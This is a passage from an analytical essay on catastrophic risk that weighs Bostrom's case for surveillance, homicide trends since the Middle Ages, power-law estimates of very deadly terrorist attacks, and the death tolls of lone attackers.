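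Bostrom can accept all of this, since he calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question and it requires only one unlucky discovery in the future. A flat trend does little to rule out a sudden jump. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a wartime American chief of staff, declared "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. But Hanson's objection lowers the probability that a black ball is close, and so reduces how much it is worth sacrificing for protection now.

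Hanson also objects to basing policy on extreme cases, because anyone can invent an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, and another that more government would cause. Hobson and Corry (2023) develop the second possibility in *Existential security*, warning that measures taken in the name of humanity could serve a global security elite. They also warn that emergency powers justified by risk could spread and become permanent, because a risk, unlike an imminent threat, never goes away.

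Bostrom concedes that surveillance could help despots and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. In an interview with UnHerd, he listed a global totalitarian surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow among the ways the human story could end prematurely. By his own account, then, surveillance could be as bad as the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. He argues that institutions can reduce this danger, for example by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can search the data. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might forestall a much worse one built in panic after the first city is destroyed.

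Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears to act, because the warning might be only days or hours and a reliable surveillance system takes years to build. He also notes that states spent over $10 trillion on their nuclear arsenals and achieved only limited disarmament, even though everyone could see the danger for decades. That record is a strong argument against relying on a last-minute treaty, but a weaker one for universal surveillance, because governments that couldn't agree to give up more of their warheads seem unlikely to build a fair and trustworthy global authority.

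Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, would rather address the danger at its source, by mapping which lines of research lead towards black balls so that governments know which to avoid. He also argues that totalitarian rule enlarges the apocalyptic residual. If so, heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. His main illustration is a character in a science-fiction novel, which is weak evidence. If Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual is right, doubling it would also change the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

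Bostrom's case has a gap, because some dangers have narrower remedies. He accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford to prevent the damage, but doubts that this will ever be true of nuclear explosions. Diseases are different because, as Nielsen notes, whether a microbe can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, which vaccines can change. Good masks, clean indoor air and fast vaccine production would protect people from a pathogen no matter who released it. Bostrom himself suggests starting with such partial measures, along with background checks in certain laboratories and closer control of DNA synthesis.

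### From nine governments to millions of people

Since 1945, countries have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 country-years without using them, including the years when South Africa had a few before dismantling them. By the rule of three, a typical nuclear state's annual chance of using one could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. If a million people each had a weapon of similar power, each person's annual chance of attacking would have to be below about one in 27 million to keep the total annual chance of an attack below 3.7 per cent. That is some 160,000 times lower than the upper limit for a state, and 27 times lower than a rate of one attacker per million people a year.

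The record does contain some evidence about individuals. Bostrom cites claims that American presidents delegated launch authority several ranks down during part of the Cold War, and more officers had the physical ability to launch than had permission. None of them launched a weapon. If, hypothetically, a thousand officers had this ability for forty years, their record would still be consistent, by the rule of three, with up to 75 attacks a year from a million people like them. The officers were also a selected group, under discipline and watched by colleagues.

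Deterrence transfers least well to widely distributed AI capabilities. Governments have more to lose than a private person, can usually be identified as the attacker, and are few enough to negotiate with. Deterrence doesn't work on someone who wants to die or expects never to be caught. A taboo against mass killing should transfer better, since nearly everyone already shares it, but among millions of people, practically every one would have to obey it. Luck is more likely to run out as more people have the capability, as in Schneier's arithmetic. In both near misses, colleagues or superiors could still intervene, as Arkhipov did, but a person acting alone has no colleague in a position to do so.

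Control of materials probably did the most to keep the number of possible attackers small, and it can work again wherever an attack needs something scarce. Biological attacks are becoming less dependent on scarce materials. Bostrom notes that American rules still focus on access to dangerous microbes, while security experts increasingly worry about information and technology, which are much easier to copy than plutonium.

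## Homicide: the long decline in everyday killing

Nearly every adult is able to kill someone, so murder rates show how people behave with a destructive power that is widely held, unlike nuclear weapons. In western Europe, the murder rate fell by more than 90% between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century.

### Eight centuries of European records

In 1278 royal judges in London reviewed every homicide since their last visit 25 years earlier. They counted 145, or about six a year. In a city of perhaps 40,000 people, that is around 15 per 100,000 a year. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) writes in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* that few of these killings were planned and that most grew out of quarrels, often after drinking and in two cases after a game of chess.

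Eisner collected nearly 400 such estimates from more than ninety publications, covering England, the Low Countries, Scandinavia, Germany, Switzerland and Italy. He added national statistics for later periods.

| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
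| 20th century | 1.4 |

The decline came at different times in different places. England's average homicide rate was already down to about 7 per 100,000 people a year in the sixteenth century, when Italy's was 47. Swedish towns still had rates of 30 to 60 around 1600, but by 1754 the national rate was 1.3. Italy's was still about 12 in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Around 1950, most European countries had the lowest rates in their known history, some as low as about 0.5.

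The early figures are rough. Most come from court records, and many killers never reached a court. In Amsterdam, a comparison with reports on dead bodies suggests that as few as one homicide in ten led to a trial. Courts became more efficient over time, so this undercount makes the decline look smaller than it was. Other errors exaggerate the decline. For example, the German and Swiss average drops from 37 to 16 after 1400, probably because the earlier figures rely on lists of banished suspects and the later ones on trials. Within any one century, the highest estimates are typically about ten times the lowest.

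Eisner replies that he is looking for a tenfold to fiftyfold change, so it hardly matters if a population estimate is wrong by half. This argument is convincing for the overall decline, because the errors would all have to be in the same direction to create it, but less so for the exact timing or for any single town.

After 1950 the trend reversed. Average homicide rates in England, the Low Countries and Scandinavia rose from 0.6 or 0.7 in the third quarter of the century to 1.2 in the next two decades. Eisner, in *Modernity Strikes Back?*, finds that fights between men in public places account for most of this rise, and for most of the decline before it. Even after the rise, the rate was about a thirtieth of the fifteenth-century average.

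### The newest figures

The global homicide rate stayed near 6 per 100,000 in the decade before 2015, then fell from 5.9 in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024, the latest year in the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Latin America and the Caribbean had a rate of 19.3, compared with 0.9 in eastern and south-eastern Asia. The estimate for sub-Saharan Africa, 11.7, is uncertain because several countries supply little data.

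The murder rate in the United States has changed much faster. It rose to 6.6 per 100,000 people in 2020 and was still at that level in 2022. It then fell to 5.1 in 2024 and 4.1 in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The 2025 rate ties 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since the bureau's estimates began in 1936, although OPB's *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (2026) notes that death records show slightly lower homicide rates in a few years of the 1950s.

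Homicide has continued to fall in 2026. The FBI's preliminary count for the first half of the year is 23 per cent lower than a year earlier, and *Murders plunge 15% in America's biggest cities* (Contreras, 2026) reports a 15 per cent drop in the largest cities for January to September.

Nobody has a good explanation for the recent fall in homicide. *What's Driving the Homicide Decline?* (Roberts, 2026) describes a meeting at which four dozen researchers assessed nearly fifty possible causes. The easing of social and economic disruption from the pandemic was the only one that a majority, 57 per cent, considered a major contributor. Adam Gelb, who heads the think tank that organised the meeting, points out in ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026) that murder fell in cities with very different policing, economies and politics.

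### Why murder trends are firmer than war trends

Although its causes are unknown, the fall in homicide is beyond doubt, unlike the decline of war. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that about 458,000 people died by homicide in 2021, or 52 an hour. Nearly all of them died in separate events that killed one or two people, so no single event can change the total much.

The US murder rate of 4.1 per 100,000 people means about 14,000 murders in 2025, some 3,100 fewer than in 2024. If murders happened independently, chance would typically shift a year's total by about its square root, or around 120, and the difference between two years by about 180. The fall was some 17 times that. Murders are not fully independent, because gangs retaliate and some killers have several victims, but even if the totals varied five times as much, the fall would be hard to attribute to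 chance. One attack that killed 100 people would have raised the 2025 total by only 0.7 per cent, whereas one war, in Ukraine, caused most of that year's deaths in state-based conflict.

However, a precisely measured rate can still be a poor guide to future years. American murders rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020 and fell by 18 per cent in 2025, and both changes were real. The large numbers also do not correct systematic errors, such as the missing trials in Amsterdam.

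### Better medicine and deadlier weapons

An attack counts as a homicide only if the victim dies, so better medical care can lower the homicide rate without anyone becoming less violent. The historian Eric Monkkonen proposed measuring this effect by how long victims took to die. Modern hospitals could have saved few of the victims who died within an hour or two, but most of those who took more than a day to die.

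Eisner reports that in mid-nineteenth-century New York, about a quarter of homicide victims died immediately, another quarter within 24 hours, and the rest later. Modern care might therefore have saved between half and three-quarters of them. If the same was true of fifteenth-century Europe, modern hospitals would have cut its homicide rate from 41 to between about 10 and 20, which is still at least seven times the twentieth-century average. Most historians also think medicine did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, and most of the decline had happened by then.

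Medicine could matter more for recent decades. According to an influential calculation from 2002, the share of serious assaults ending in death fell by about two-thirds in the United States between 1960 and 1999. Without that fall, the country might have had as many as 70,000 homicides a year in the 1990s, three or four times the actual number. But the calculation used police records, and police had begun to record many minor incidents as serious assaults. Eckberg (2014), in *Trends in Conflict*, instead used a national survey that asks people about their injuries, and found that the share of serious injuries ending in death stayed about the same from 1973 to 1999. Injuries are a better measure than police categories, so medicine probably had a much smaller effect than the earlier calculation implied.

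Since the 1990s, the murder rate seems to have understated the decline in fighting. Berg and Rogers (2025), in *Trends in the Lethality of Crime*, compared homicides with the assaults that Americans reported in the same survey. Between 1994 and 2020 the assault rate fell by 80 per cent, but the homicide rate fell by only 29 per cent, because the number of deaths per 1,000 assaults rose from 2.0 to 7.2:

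share of assaults remaining × change in deaths per assault = 0.20 × 3.6 ≈ 0.7

Berg and Rogers suspect that guns became more common and more powerful. If so, deadlier weapons cancelled most of the benefit of a large fall in violence, and any technology that makes killing easier could do the same. But attacks without guns also became 2.7 times as lethal, which changes in guns can't explain. The survey may also overstate the decline in assaults, because young black men, who face some of the highest risks, often don't answer it, and participation fell in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

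### Pinker's larger thesis and its critics

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker places Eisner's figures in a much longer history of declining violence. He argues that the first states reduced raiding and feuding, and that murder later fell across Europe. From the Enlightenment onwards, governments abolished slavery, judicial torture and many cruel punishments. He also argues that wars declined after 1945, the claim he and Taleb disputed, and that many societies have become less tolerant of violence against women, children and minorities in recent decades. In his account, people are still drawn to revenge, dominance and ideology, but institutions and culture increasingly favour self-control, empathy and reason.

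Anthropologists have mostly disputed the earliest part of this account. Pinker cites a set of prehistoric burial sites where, on average, about 15 per cent of people died violently. R. Brian Ferguson objects that the set over-represents unusually violent sites. Douglas Fry argues that among nomadic foragers, whose way of life is closest to that of most early humans, killings usually come from personal disputes and seldom from war. If they are right, the first states did not end constant warfare, but the decline since the Middle Ages would still stand because Eisner's figures begin in the thirteenth century.

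Some historians reject the medieval figures too. Peter Schuster, who studied the court records of fifteenth-century Constance, argued against calculating homicide rates from such sources, but Eisner still included Schuster's numbers. Others think it futile to compare killings across centuries in which violence had different meanings. Those meanings help explain why men fought over an insult, but they don't change how many people were killed, and most of the old cases would be crimes today. In a close study of 111 homicide cases from Huntingdonshire in 1286, 90 per cent were clearly acts of aggression.

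A more damaging criticism is that murder rates leave out killing by governments. *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), a collection edited by the historians Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale, accuses Pinker of neglecting colonial violence. In Eisner's own table, the average homicide rate for Germany and Switzerland from 1925 to 1949 was 1.4 per 100,000, one of the lowest in their history. In the same period the German state murdered about six million Jews. A low rate of everyday killing did not protect against people who wanted mass death and controlled a government.

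The causes are also in dispute. Eisner warns that researchers devised most explanations after seeing the trend. The rise after 1950 is hard for Pinker to explain, because European states remained strong and trade grew while murder increased. He attributes the rise to a loosening of self-restraint in the 1960s, which is possible but looks like an explanation added to rescue his theory. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (2024) offers a rival theory that low homicide depends mainly on successful nation building.

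### Would the same forces restrain a mass killer?

Even if Pinker is right about the causes of the decline, the effect of each one depends on the killer's situation. A person who can kill from a distance, anonymously or without expecting to survive is in a different situation from a man in a tavern brawl.

Pinker attributes much of the decline to the state's monopoly on force. Courts and police punish killers, so potential attackers have more to fear and victims' families have less need to take revenge. This system works well against everyday murder because killer and victim usually have some connection. In the FBI data for 2025, police identified the killer as a stranger for only about one in six homicide victims, though they often don't know who the killer was. Like nuclear deterrence, the threat of punishment does little to deter attackers who are anonymous or want to die.

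Punishment can even attract such people. In most places and periods women have rarely made up more than 15 per cent of killers, but in early eighteenth-century Stockholm they made up more than 40 per cent. According to research that Eisner describes, many were suicidal and believed that suicide led to eternal hell. They killed someone else, usually their own child, so that the state would execute them and they could eventually reach heaven. The state can still work to prevent attacks by people like this, because intercepting plans and restricting materials don't depend on fear.

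Commerce gives people a reason to keep others alive, because they benefit from trading with them. This incentive works even when an attacker can't be identified, because a catastrophe would ruin the attacker's livelihood too. But it restrains only people who expect to have a future and value it. At most, prosperity might reduce the number of people who feel they have nothing to lose.

Of Pinker's mechanisms, self-control, which he takes from the sociologist Norbert Elias, applies least well to AI-enabled attacks. Elias argued that as states grew stronger and people came to depend on each other economically, they learned to restrain their impulses and think ahead. This fits Eisner's evidence well, since most of the decline came from fewer fights between men. More self-control would prevent many stabbings, but Amodei's disturbed loner lacks patience, so it might also make a few mass killers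 more competent.

Changing norms should transfer best. A person who finds killing abhorrent will not do it even if they could escape detection or want to die. Distance probably weakens this aversion, though, because the attacker never has to see the victims. Norms also fail with people who think that killing is a duty, and Pinker counts ideology among the main causes of the worst atrocities. A moral rule, the absolute ban on suicide, was partly responsible for the Stockholm murders.

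### The average and the extreme

Even a perfectly measured murder rate contains almost no information about how many people want to kill on a huge scale. Imagine two countries with 100 million people each and 1,000 killings a year, or one per 100,000. Ten people in Country A want to kill as many others as they can, compared with 1,000 in Country B. In both countries, one in a hundred of these people makes an attempt each year, and with existing weapons each attempt kills two people on average. Would-be mass killers then cause an average of 0.2 deaths a year in Country A and 20 in Country B, and everyday murders make up the rest. If a new tool gave each attempt a 10 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, and attempts remained as frequent, they would cause an average of about 100 deaths a year in Country A and 10,000 in Country B.

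| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People who want mass death | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attempts a year | 0.1 | 10 |
| Killings a year with existing weapons | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected killings a year with the new tool | about 1,100 | about 11,000 |

The two countries had the same murder rate before the tool became available, but afterwards the expected toll was ten times higher in Country B. If a long decline had first cut everyday killings in Country B by nine-tenths, from 980 to 98, its murder rate would have dropped by 88 per cent, but its expected toll with the new tool would have dropped by only 8 per cent, from 10,980 to 10,098.

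This example assumes that the wish for mass death is separate from ordinary violence. If the two were degrees of a single trait that followed a bell curve, Eisner's figures would be very good news, because a general decline would reduce the extreme by a larger factor than ordinary violence. Shifting the whole curve down by half a standard deviation cuts the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original average by a factor of 3.7, and the share more than four above it by a factor of 9.

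Different kinds of killing have declined at different speeds, which is evidence against a single trait behind them all. As fights between men became rarer in Europe, murders within families became a larger share of the total. The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* reports that since 2015 the homicide rate for women has fallen only half as fast as the rate for men, and that nearly 60 per cent of the women killed in 2024 were killed by a partner or relative. If killings at home and in the street can follow such different trends, the number of people who want mass death could have stayed the same or grown throughout the decline without noticeably changing the murder rate.

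## Terrorist attacks since 1968: the chance of a very deadly one

We can learn almost nothing from murder rates about the few people who want to kill on a large scale, but records of terrorism include some of them. In the deadliest terrorist attack so far, on 11 September 2001 (9/11), al-Qaeda hijackers killed 2,749 people in New York and more near Washington and in Pennsylvania. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the New York attack was an outlier or roughly what we should expect from the record of smaller attacks.

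They used a database from the RAND Corporation and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, which covers violence meant to create fear for political purposes. It lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They estimate that, over those forty years, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the 2001 attack in New York was between 11 and 35 per cent.

### Calculating the chance

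Clauset and Woodard excluded the New York attack from the data because including it would have raised the estimate of its own probability. The deadliest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people. They also excluded attacks with fewer than ten deaths, since a power law fits only the larger ones. That left 994 attacks, whose death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.4.

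A simple version of the estimate takes three lines:

chance that an attack with at least 10 deaths reaches 2,749 = (2,749 / 10)^−1.4 ≈ 0.000385, or about 1 in 2,600

expected number among 994 such attacks = 994 × 0.000385 ≈ 0.38

chance of at least one = 1 − e^−0.38 ≈ 0.32

Starting the curve at one death instead of ten would lower the estimate to 18 per cent, but that curve underestimates how common large attacks are. It implies that only 4 per cent of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, when the real share is 7.5 per cent.

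The estimated chance depends heavily on the exponent, which has a margin of error of about 0.1. An exponent of 2.3 gives a chance of 49 per cent, and one of 2.5 gives 20 per cent. To allow for this, Clauset and Woodard used the bootstrap. They made 10,000 imitation databases by drawing attacks at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, so that a very deadly attack might appear three times in one imitation and not at all in another. They fitted a new curve to each, calculated the chance of an attack as deadly as the one in New York, and averaged the results.

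They also tried two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential. Both fall faster than a power law at extreme sizes, but they fit the recorded attacks about equally well.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point chosen afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
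| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Even 11 per cent is far too high to call the attack a statistical outlier, and Clauset and Woodard conclude that it wasn't one. But the range of 11 to 35 per cent understates the uncertainty. When they split the attacks by weapon and fitted each group separately, the chance rose to 56 per cent. When they used the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, it was 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85. For attacks in rich countries alone, the chance was 3 per cent when software set the starting point of the curve and 23 per cent when they fixed it at ten deaths.

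The tail for terrorist attacks is much lighter than the one for wars, with an exponent of 2.4 instead of about 1.5. If the power law is right, attacks at least as deadly as the one in New York would cause about 11 per cent of all deaths in attacks that kill ten or more people, so ordinary attacks account for a larger share of deaths from terrorism than ordinary wars do of deaths from war.

### Which attacks resemble 9/11?

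The journal published six comments on the paper, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter (2013) wrote the most damaging one, about which attacks to use when fitting the curve. They used the generalised Pareto distribution, which can have a heavy or a light tail and which Cirillo and Taleb fitted to wars. The more they restricted the data to very deadly attacks, the less likely 9/11 looked.

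| Attacks used | Number | Estimated chance of an attack like 9/11 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 9% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | nearly 0% (at most 0.2%) |

Reich and Porter doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11. They give the example of rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to the extreme rain from tropical storms. Mohler (2013) found a similar problem with bombings. Fitting a single power law gave a 37 per cent chance of a bombing as deadly as the New York attack, but fitting a separate exponent to the 43 deadliest bombings cut the estimate to about 4 per cent.

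In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard reply that a flexible curve fitted to a few dozen attacks can easily follow chance patterns in the data, and that a simpler curve reduces this risk. They also favour the power law because it is the only one of these curves with any published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. This second argument is weak, since they admit that researchers still disagree about which explanation, if any, is correct.

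Leaving out 9/11 makes sense when testing whether it was an outlier, but estimates of future risk should include it. An attack that deadly did happen, which favours a model that gave it a 30 per cent chance over one that gave it 0.2 per cent or less by a factor of at least 150. Reich and Porter could answer that 9/11, like a tropical storm, had causes of its own. In that case the best guide is its own frequency of once in forty years, which implies a 22 per cent chance per decade. But a rate based on one event is extremely uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval for that chance runs from under 1 per cent to 75 per cent.

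Several critics disputed the assumption that every attack is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Schoenberg (2013) expects attacks to come in clusters, as earthquakes do. Gill (2013) points out that home-grown terrorism has declined sharply in western Europe and spread in Russia and India, so a forty-year database probably covers several different eras. White (2013) uses American presidents to illustrate the danger of assuming a constant rate. Assassins killed three of the ten presidents who held office between 1865 and 1901. Someone extrapolating from that record in 1902 would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

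Clauset and Woodard answer that their method doesn't require independence and could include clustering if researchers understood it better. In their data, the number of attacks appears much less stable than the distribution of death tolls. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8 per cent. Over a decade, it is therefore tolerable to assume an unchanging distribution of death tolls but not a constant rate of attacks.

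The stated margins of error are also sometimes too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on artificial data for which they knew the true chance. In two of their six tests, intervals that should have contained it 90 per cent of the time did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. In one of these two, the program tended to choose tails that were too heavy.

### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

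Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance that at least one attack between 2012 and 2021 would be as deadly as the one in New York. They put the New York attack back into the data and tried three rates of deadly attacks: 400 a year, the rate around 2000; 2,000 a year, which they treated as the status quo; and a pessimistic 10,000 a year.

| Deadly attacks a year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
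|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

The number of attacks matters more than the choice of curve. Mohler separately forecast that 1,000 to 3,000 attacks during the decade would each kill at least ten people. The status quo rate implies about 1,650, which is within that range, so he considered the status quo scenario the most likely.

No attack in those ten years killed as many people as the one in New York. This barely tests the forecast, because at 2,000 deadly attacks a year the three curves gave a 54 to 81 per cent chance of that outcome. The outcome favours the log-normal over the power law by a factor of only 1.5. At 10,000 deadly attacks a year it would be much more surprising, since the power law gave only a 6 per cent chance of a decade without an attack that large.

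The true rate was probably closer to 2,000. The Institute for Economics & Peace, a Sydney think tank, reports that the TerrorismTracker database contains more than 76,000 incidents from 2007 to 2025, or about 4,000 a year (*Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge*, 2026). Many of those incidents killed nobody. The comparison is rough because the two databases define terrorism differently.

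### What counts as one attack

Whether the forecast failed depends partly on how researchers divide violence into attacks. In June 2014 the Islamic State group murdered well over a thousand captured Iraqi recruits near Camp Speicher, a military base. That August it caused the deaths of thousands of Yazidis, a religious minority, around Sinjar. The Yazidi deaths were spread over many villages and many days, and some victims died of thirst or hunger while under siege. A database that counted these deaths as one terrorist attack might include an event as deadly as 9/11 in the forecast decade.

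The database that Clauset and Woodard used counts an attack on one target in one city on one day as one event, as Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) explain in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. The attacks of 11 September 2001 therefore appear as three events. By the same rule, the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 would be many events, because the attackers struck a music festival, army bases and numerous villages. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) lists the deadliest attack of 2023 as a single event with over 1,100 deaths. Combining attacks into one event makes the tail heavier than splitting them does, as with the Mongol invasions in lists of wars.

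The boundary between terrorism and war matters even more. The second-deadliest event in the Global Terrorism Database up to 2007, a massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees during the Rwandan genocide, is not in the RAND database.

The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 5,582 deaths from 2,944 terrorist attacks in 2025. Deaths were 28 per cent lower than in 2024 and about half the 2015 peak of 10,882. Both deaths and attacks were the lowest since the series began in 2007. About 70 per cent of the deaths were in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Only 1 per cent of deaths happened outside countries affected by conflict.

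The deadliest attack of 2025 killed about 120 soldiers in Burkina Faso, or 2 per cent of the year's terrorism deaths. Half of the twenty deadliest attacks were mainly on soldiers or military positions, and many people would call these acts of war. But the index gives Sudan a score of zero, meaning no impact from terrorism, despite the mass killing of civilians at El Fasher in 2025. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mounting Fatalities Linked to Militant Islamist Violence in Africa amid Shifting Tactics* (2026) links more than 20,000 deaths a year to militant Islamist violence in Africa alone, over three times the index's figure for terrorism worldwide.

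Deaths from terrorism in Western countries rose from 15 in 2024 to 57 in 2025. Two attacks, in New Orleans and at Bondi Beach in Sydney, caused 29 of the 57. When yearly totals are this small, one or two deadly attacks can cause a steep rise, so the increase is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

### Different weapons, similar curves

Clauset and colleagues counted everyone killed or injured in 10,878 attacks between 1968 and 2006 and found a power law for each of the main types of weapon.

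| Weapon | Attacks | Exponent | Most people killed or injured in one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 2.5 | 5,213 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 2.4 | 1,058 |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 2.2 | 5,010 |
| Knives | 254 | 2.6 | 107 |
| Fire | 133 | 1.9 | 1,200 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 | 5,012 |

This regularity gives some reason to think that the pattern might extend to new methods. Clauset and Woodard fitted their model to only the attacks from before 1998, which were mostly international, and estimated a 48 per cent chance of an international attack as deadly as the one in New York over the forty years. An analyst in 1998 could therefore have seen that such an attack was quite possible without guessing that the killers would fly airliners into buildings.

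Small groups also seem able to carry out very deadly attacks with these weapons, since Clauset and Gleditsch found that larger groups' attacks were no deadlier.

But a curve can match the recorded attacks and still be wrong about larger ones. The curve for knives gives about a 1 per cent chance that a single attack would have killed 2,749 people, and the curve for firearms gives 12 per cent. Mohler calculated that the power law for all weapons implies a 5 per cent chance that the deadliest attack of the period would kill about 12,000 people or more. He doubts that a knife or gun attack could cause 10,000 casualties. These curves don't account for how many people an attacker can physically reach, so they may exaggerate the danger from familiar weapons and miss the danger from new ones.

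The exponent for chemical and biological attacks is a poor basis for any forecast, because it is estimated from only 19 attacks and one of them accounts for about 96 per cent of the people killed or injured. That was the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, and Clauset and colleagues warn that its casualty figure is too high.

### Weapons missing from the data

If nobody has used a weapon, there are no attacks with it to fit a model to. The bootstrap cannot solve this, because it resamples only attacks that happened. It measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of bombings and shootings, but leaves out the possibility of a different kind of attack.

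A weapon that doesn't appear in the database could still add substantially to future risk. If none of 13,274 deadly attacks used a certain weapon, then by the rule of three its share of such attacks could still be as high as about one in 4,400. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, that would be four or five attacks a decade. Suppose each had a 5 per cent chance of killing as many people as the New York attack. Together they would add about a 20 per cent chance per decade of an attack that deadly, roughly as much as the log-normal forecast for all existing weapons at that rate of attacks. Even this limit assumes that the weapon stays as hard to obtain as it was in the past.

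Past death tolls also depend on both what attackers wanted and what they were able to do. Gill argues that terrorists kill mainly to frighten people and change policy, so a higher death toll isn't always more useful to them. The murder of one off-duty soldier in London in May 2013 attracted far more attention in the West than attacks that killed 449 people in Iraq the same month. Clauset and Gleditsch add that very deadly attacks can provoke repression and drive away sympathisers. A more powerful weapon might change most groups' behaviour little if they deliberately stopped short of enormous tolls, but it might raise the tolls enormously if they killed as many people as they could. We can't tell which is true from the sizes of past attacks, and databases of completed attacks omit plots that failed or that the police stopped.

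A contagious disease can keep spreading without further action by the attacker. Among the weapons in the table, only some biological ones might do this. How far the disease spreads depends mostly on how many others each infected person infects. Suppose an attacker infects ten people. If each case leads to 0.8 new cases on average, the outbreak dies out after about 50 infections in total. If each case leads to two and nothing slows the spread, the total reaches about 20,000 after ten more rounds of infection and 21 million after twenty.

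If attacks follow the power law fitted to past ones, only about one in 4,500 of those that kill at least 50 people would kill at least 20,000. With a contagious disease, the same initial release could cause either 50 infections or 20,000, depending on whether each case leads, on average, to fewer or more than one other. The data on attacks with bombs, guns and knives reflect no such threshold.

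## Lone killers and small groups: how many people they have killed

Nineteen hijackers, backed by a larger organisation, killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, thinks that no one could kill that many people alone. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 essay he has since updated, he proposes that "the power of an individual to kill others has not increased over time", and argues that someone working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 200 or even 2,000 years ago.

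Kelly asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill alone, and the answer was several hundred. He found that nobody on Wikipedia's long list of rampage killers had killed more than 100 people. He got much the same figure for drones and machine guns as for fire, poison or sinking a boat. If he is right, centuries of invention have hardly changed the harm a successful lone attacker does.

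### The record by method

Well-documented cases fit Kelly's estimate of hundreds. The table gives one of the deadliest attacks by a single person for each of four methods.

| Method | Attack | People killed, besides the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Utøya island, Norway, 2011 | 69 |
| Vehicle | Nice, France, 2016 | 86 |
| Airliner crashed by its co-pilot | Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | 149 |
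| Arson | Daegu subway, South Korea, 2003 | 192 |

Two of these attacks killed more than 100 people, but none killed close to 1,000. The death tolls depended heavily on how many people were within reach. The Germanwings co-pilot killed everyone on board, and in Daegu most of the victims were on a second train that pulled in beside the burning one. An arsonist could have set fire to a crowded theatre two centuries ago, so Kelly is probably right that one person could already kill hundreds then. But he gives no figures for earlier centuries, and the records are too patchy to test his claim properly.

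Small groups have killed similar numbers per attacker. Nine suicide bombers killed about 250 people, or about 28 each, in the Easter Sunday bombings in Sri Lanka (University at Albany, 2019). Kelly estimates that the September 11 hijackers killed at most about 150 people each.

Even with a ceiling in the hundreds, lone attackers can become deadlier, and in the United States they have. *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?* (Lankford and Silver, 2020) examined 165 public mass shootings between 1966 and August 2019, each with at least four victims killed. The average number killed rose from 6.2 before 2010 to 9.1 from then on, even though police tactics and emergency medicine had improved. The median was five in both periods, so the increase came from the deadliest shootings rather than the typical one.

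Two attacks, in Orlando in 2016 (49 dead) and Las Vegas in 2017 (58 dead), account for more than half of the rise in the average. Without them the later average would be about 7.5. But the share of shootings with at least eight deaths also rose, from 15 to 32 per cent, and one or two extreme cases can't explain that. Chance alone would produce so large a difference only about one time in a hundred. Lankford and Silver chose 2010 as the dividing line after seeing the data, though, so the true probability is higher.

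They attribute the rise to changes in attackers' motives as well as their weapons. More attackers seek fame, and fame-seekers kill on average more than twice as many people as other mass shooters. More also study earlier attacks, plan for a long time and buy semi-automatic rifles. If this is right, earlier tolls were low partly because fewer attackers were trying for a record, and one person with a gun could have killed more people than those tolls suggest.

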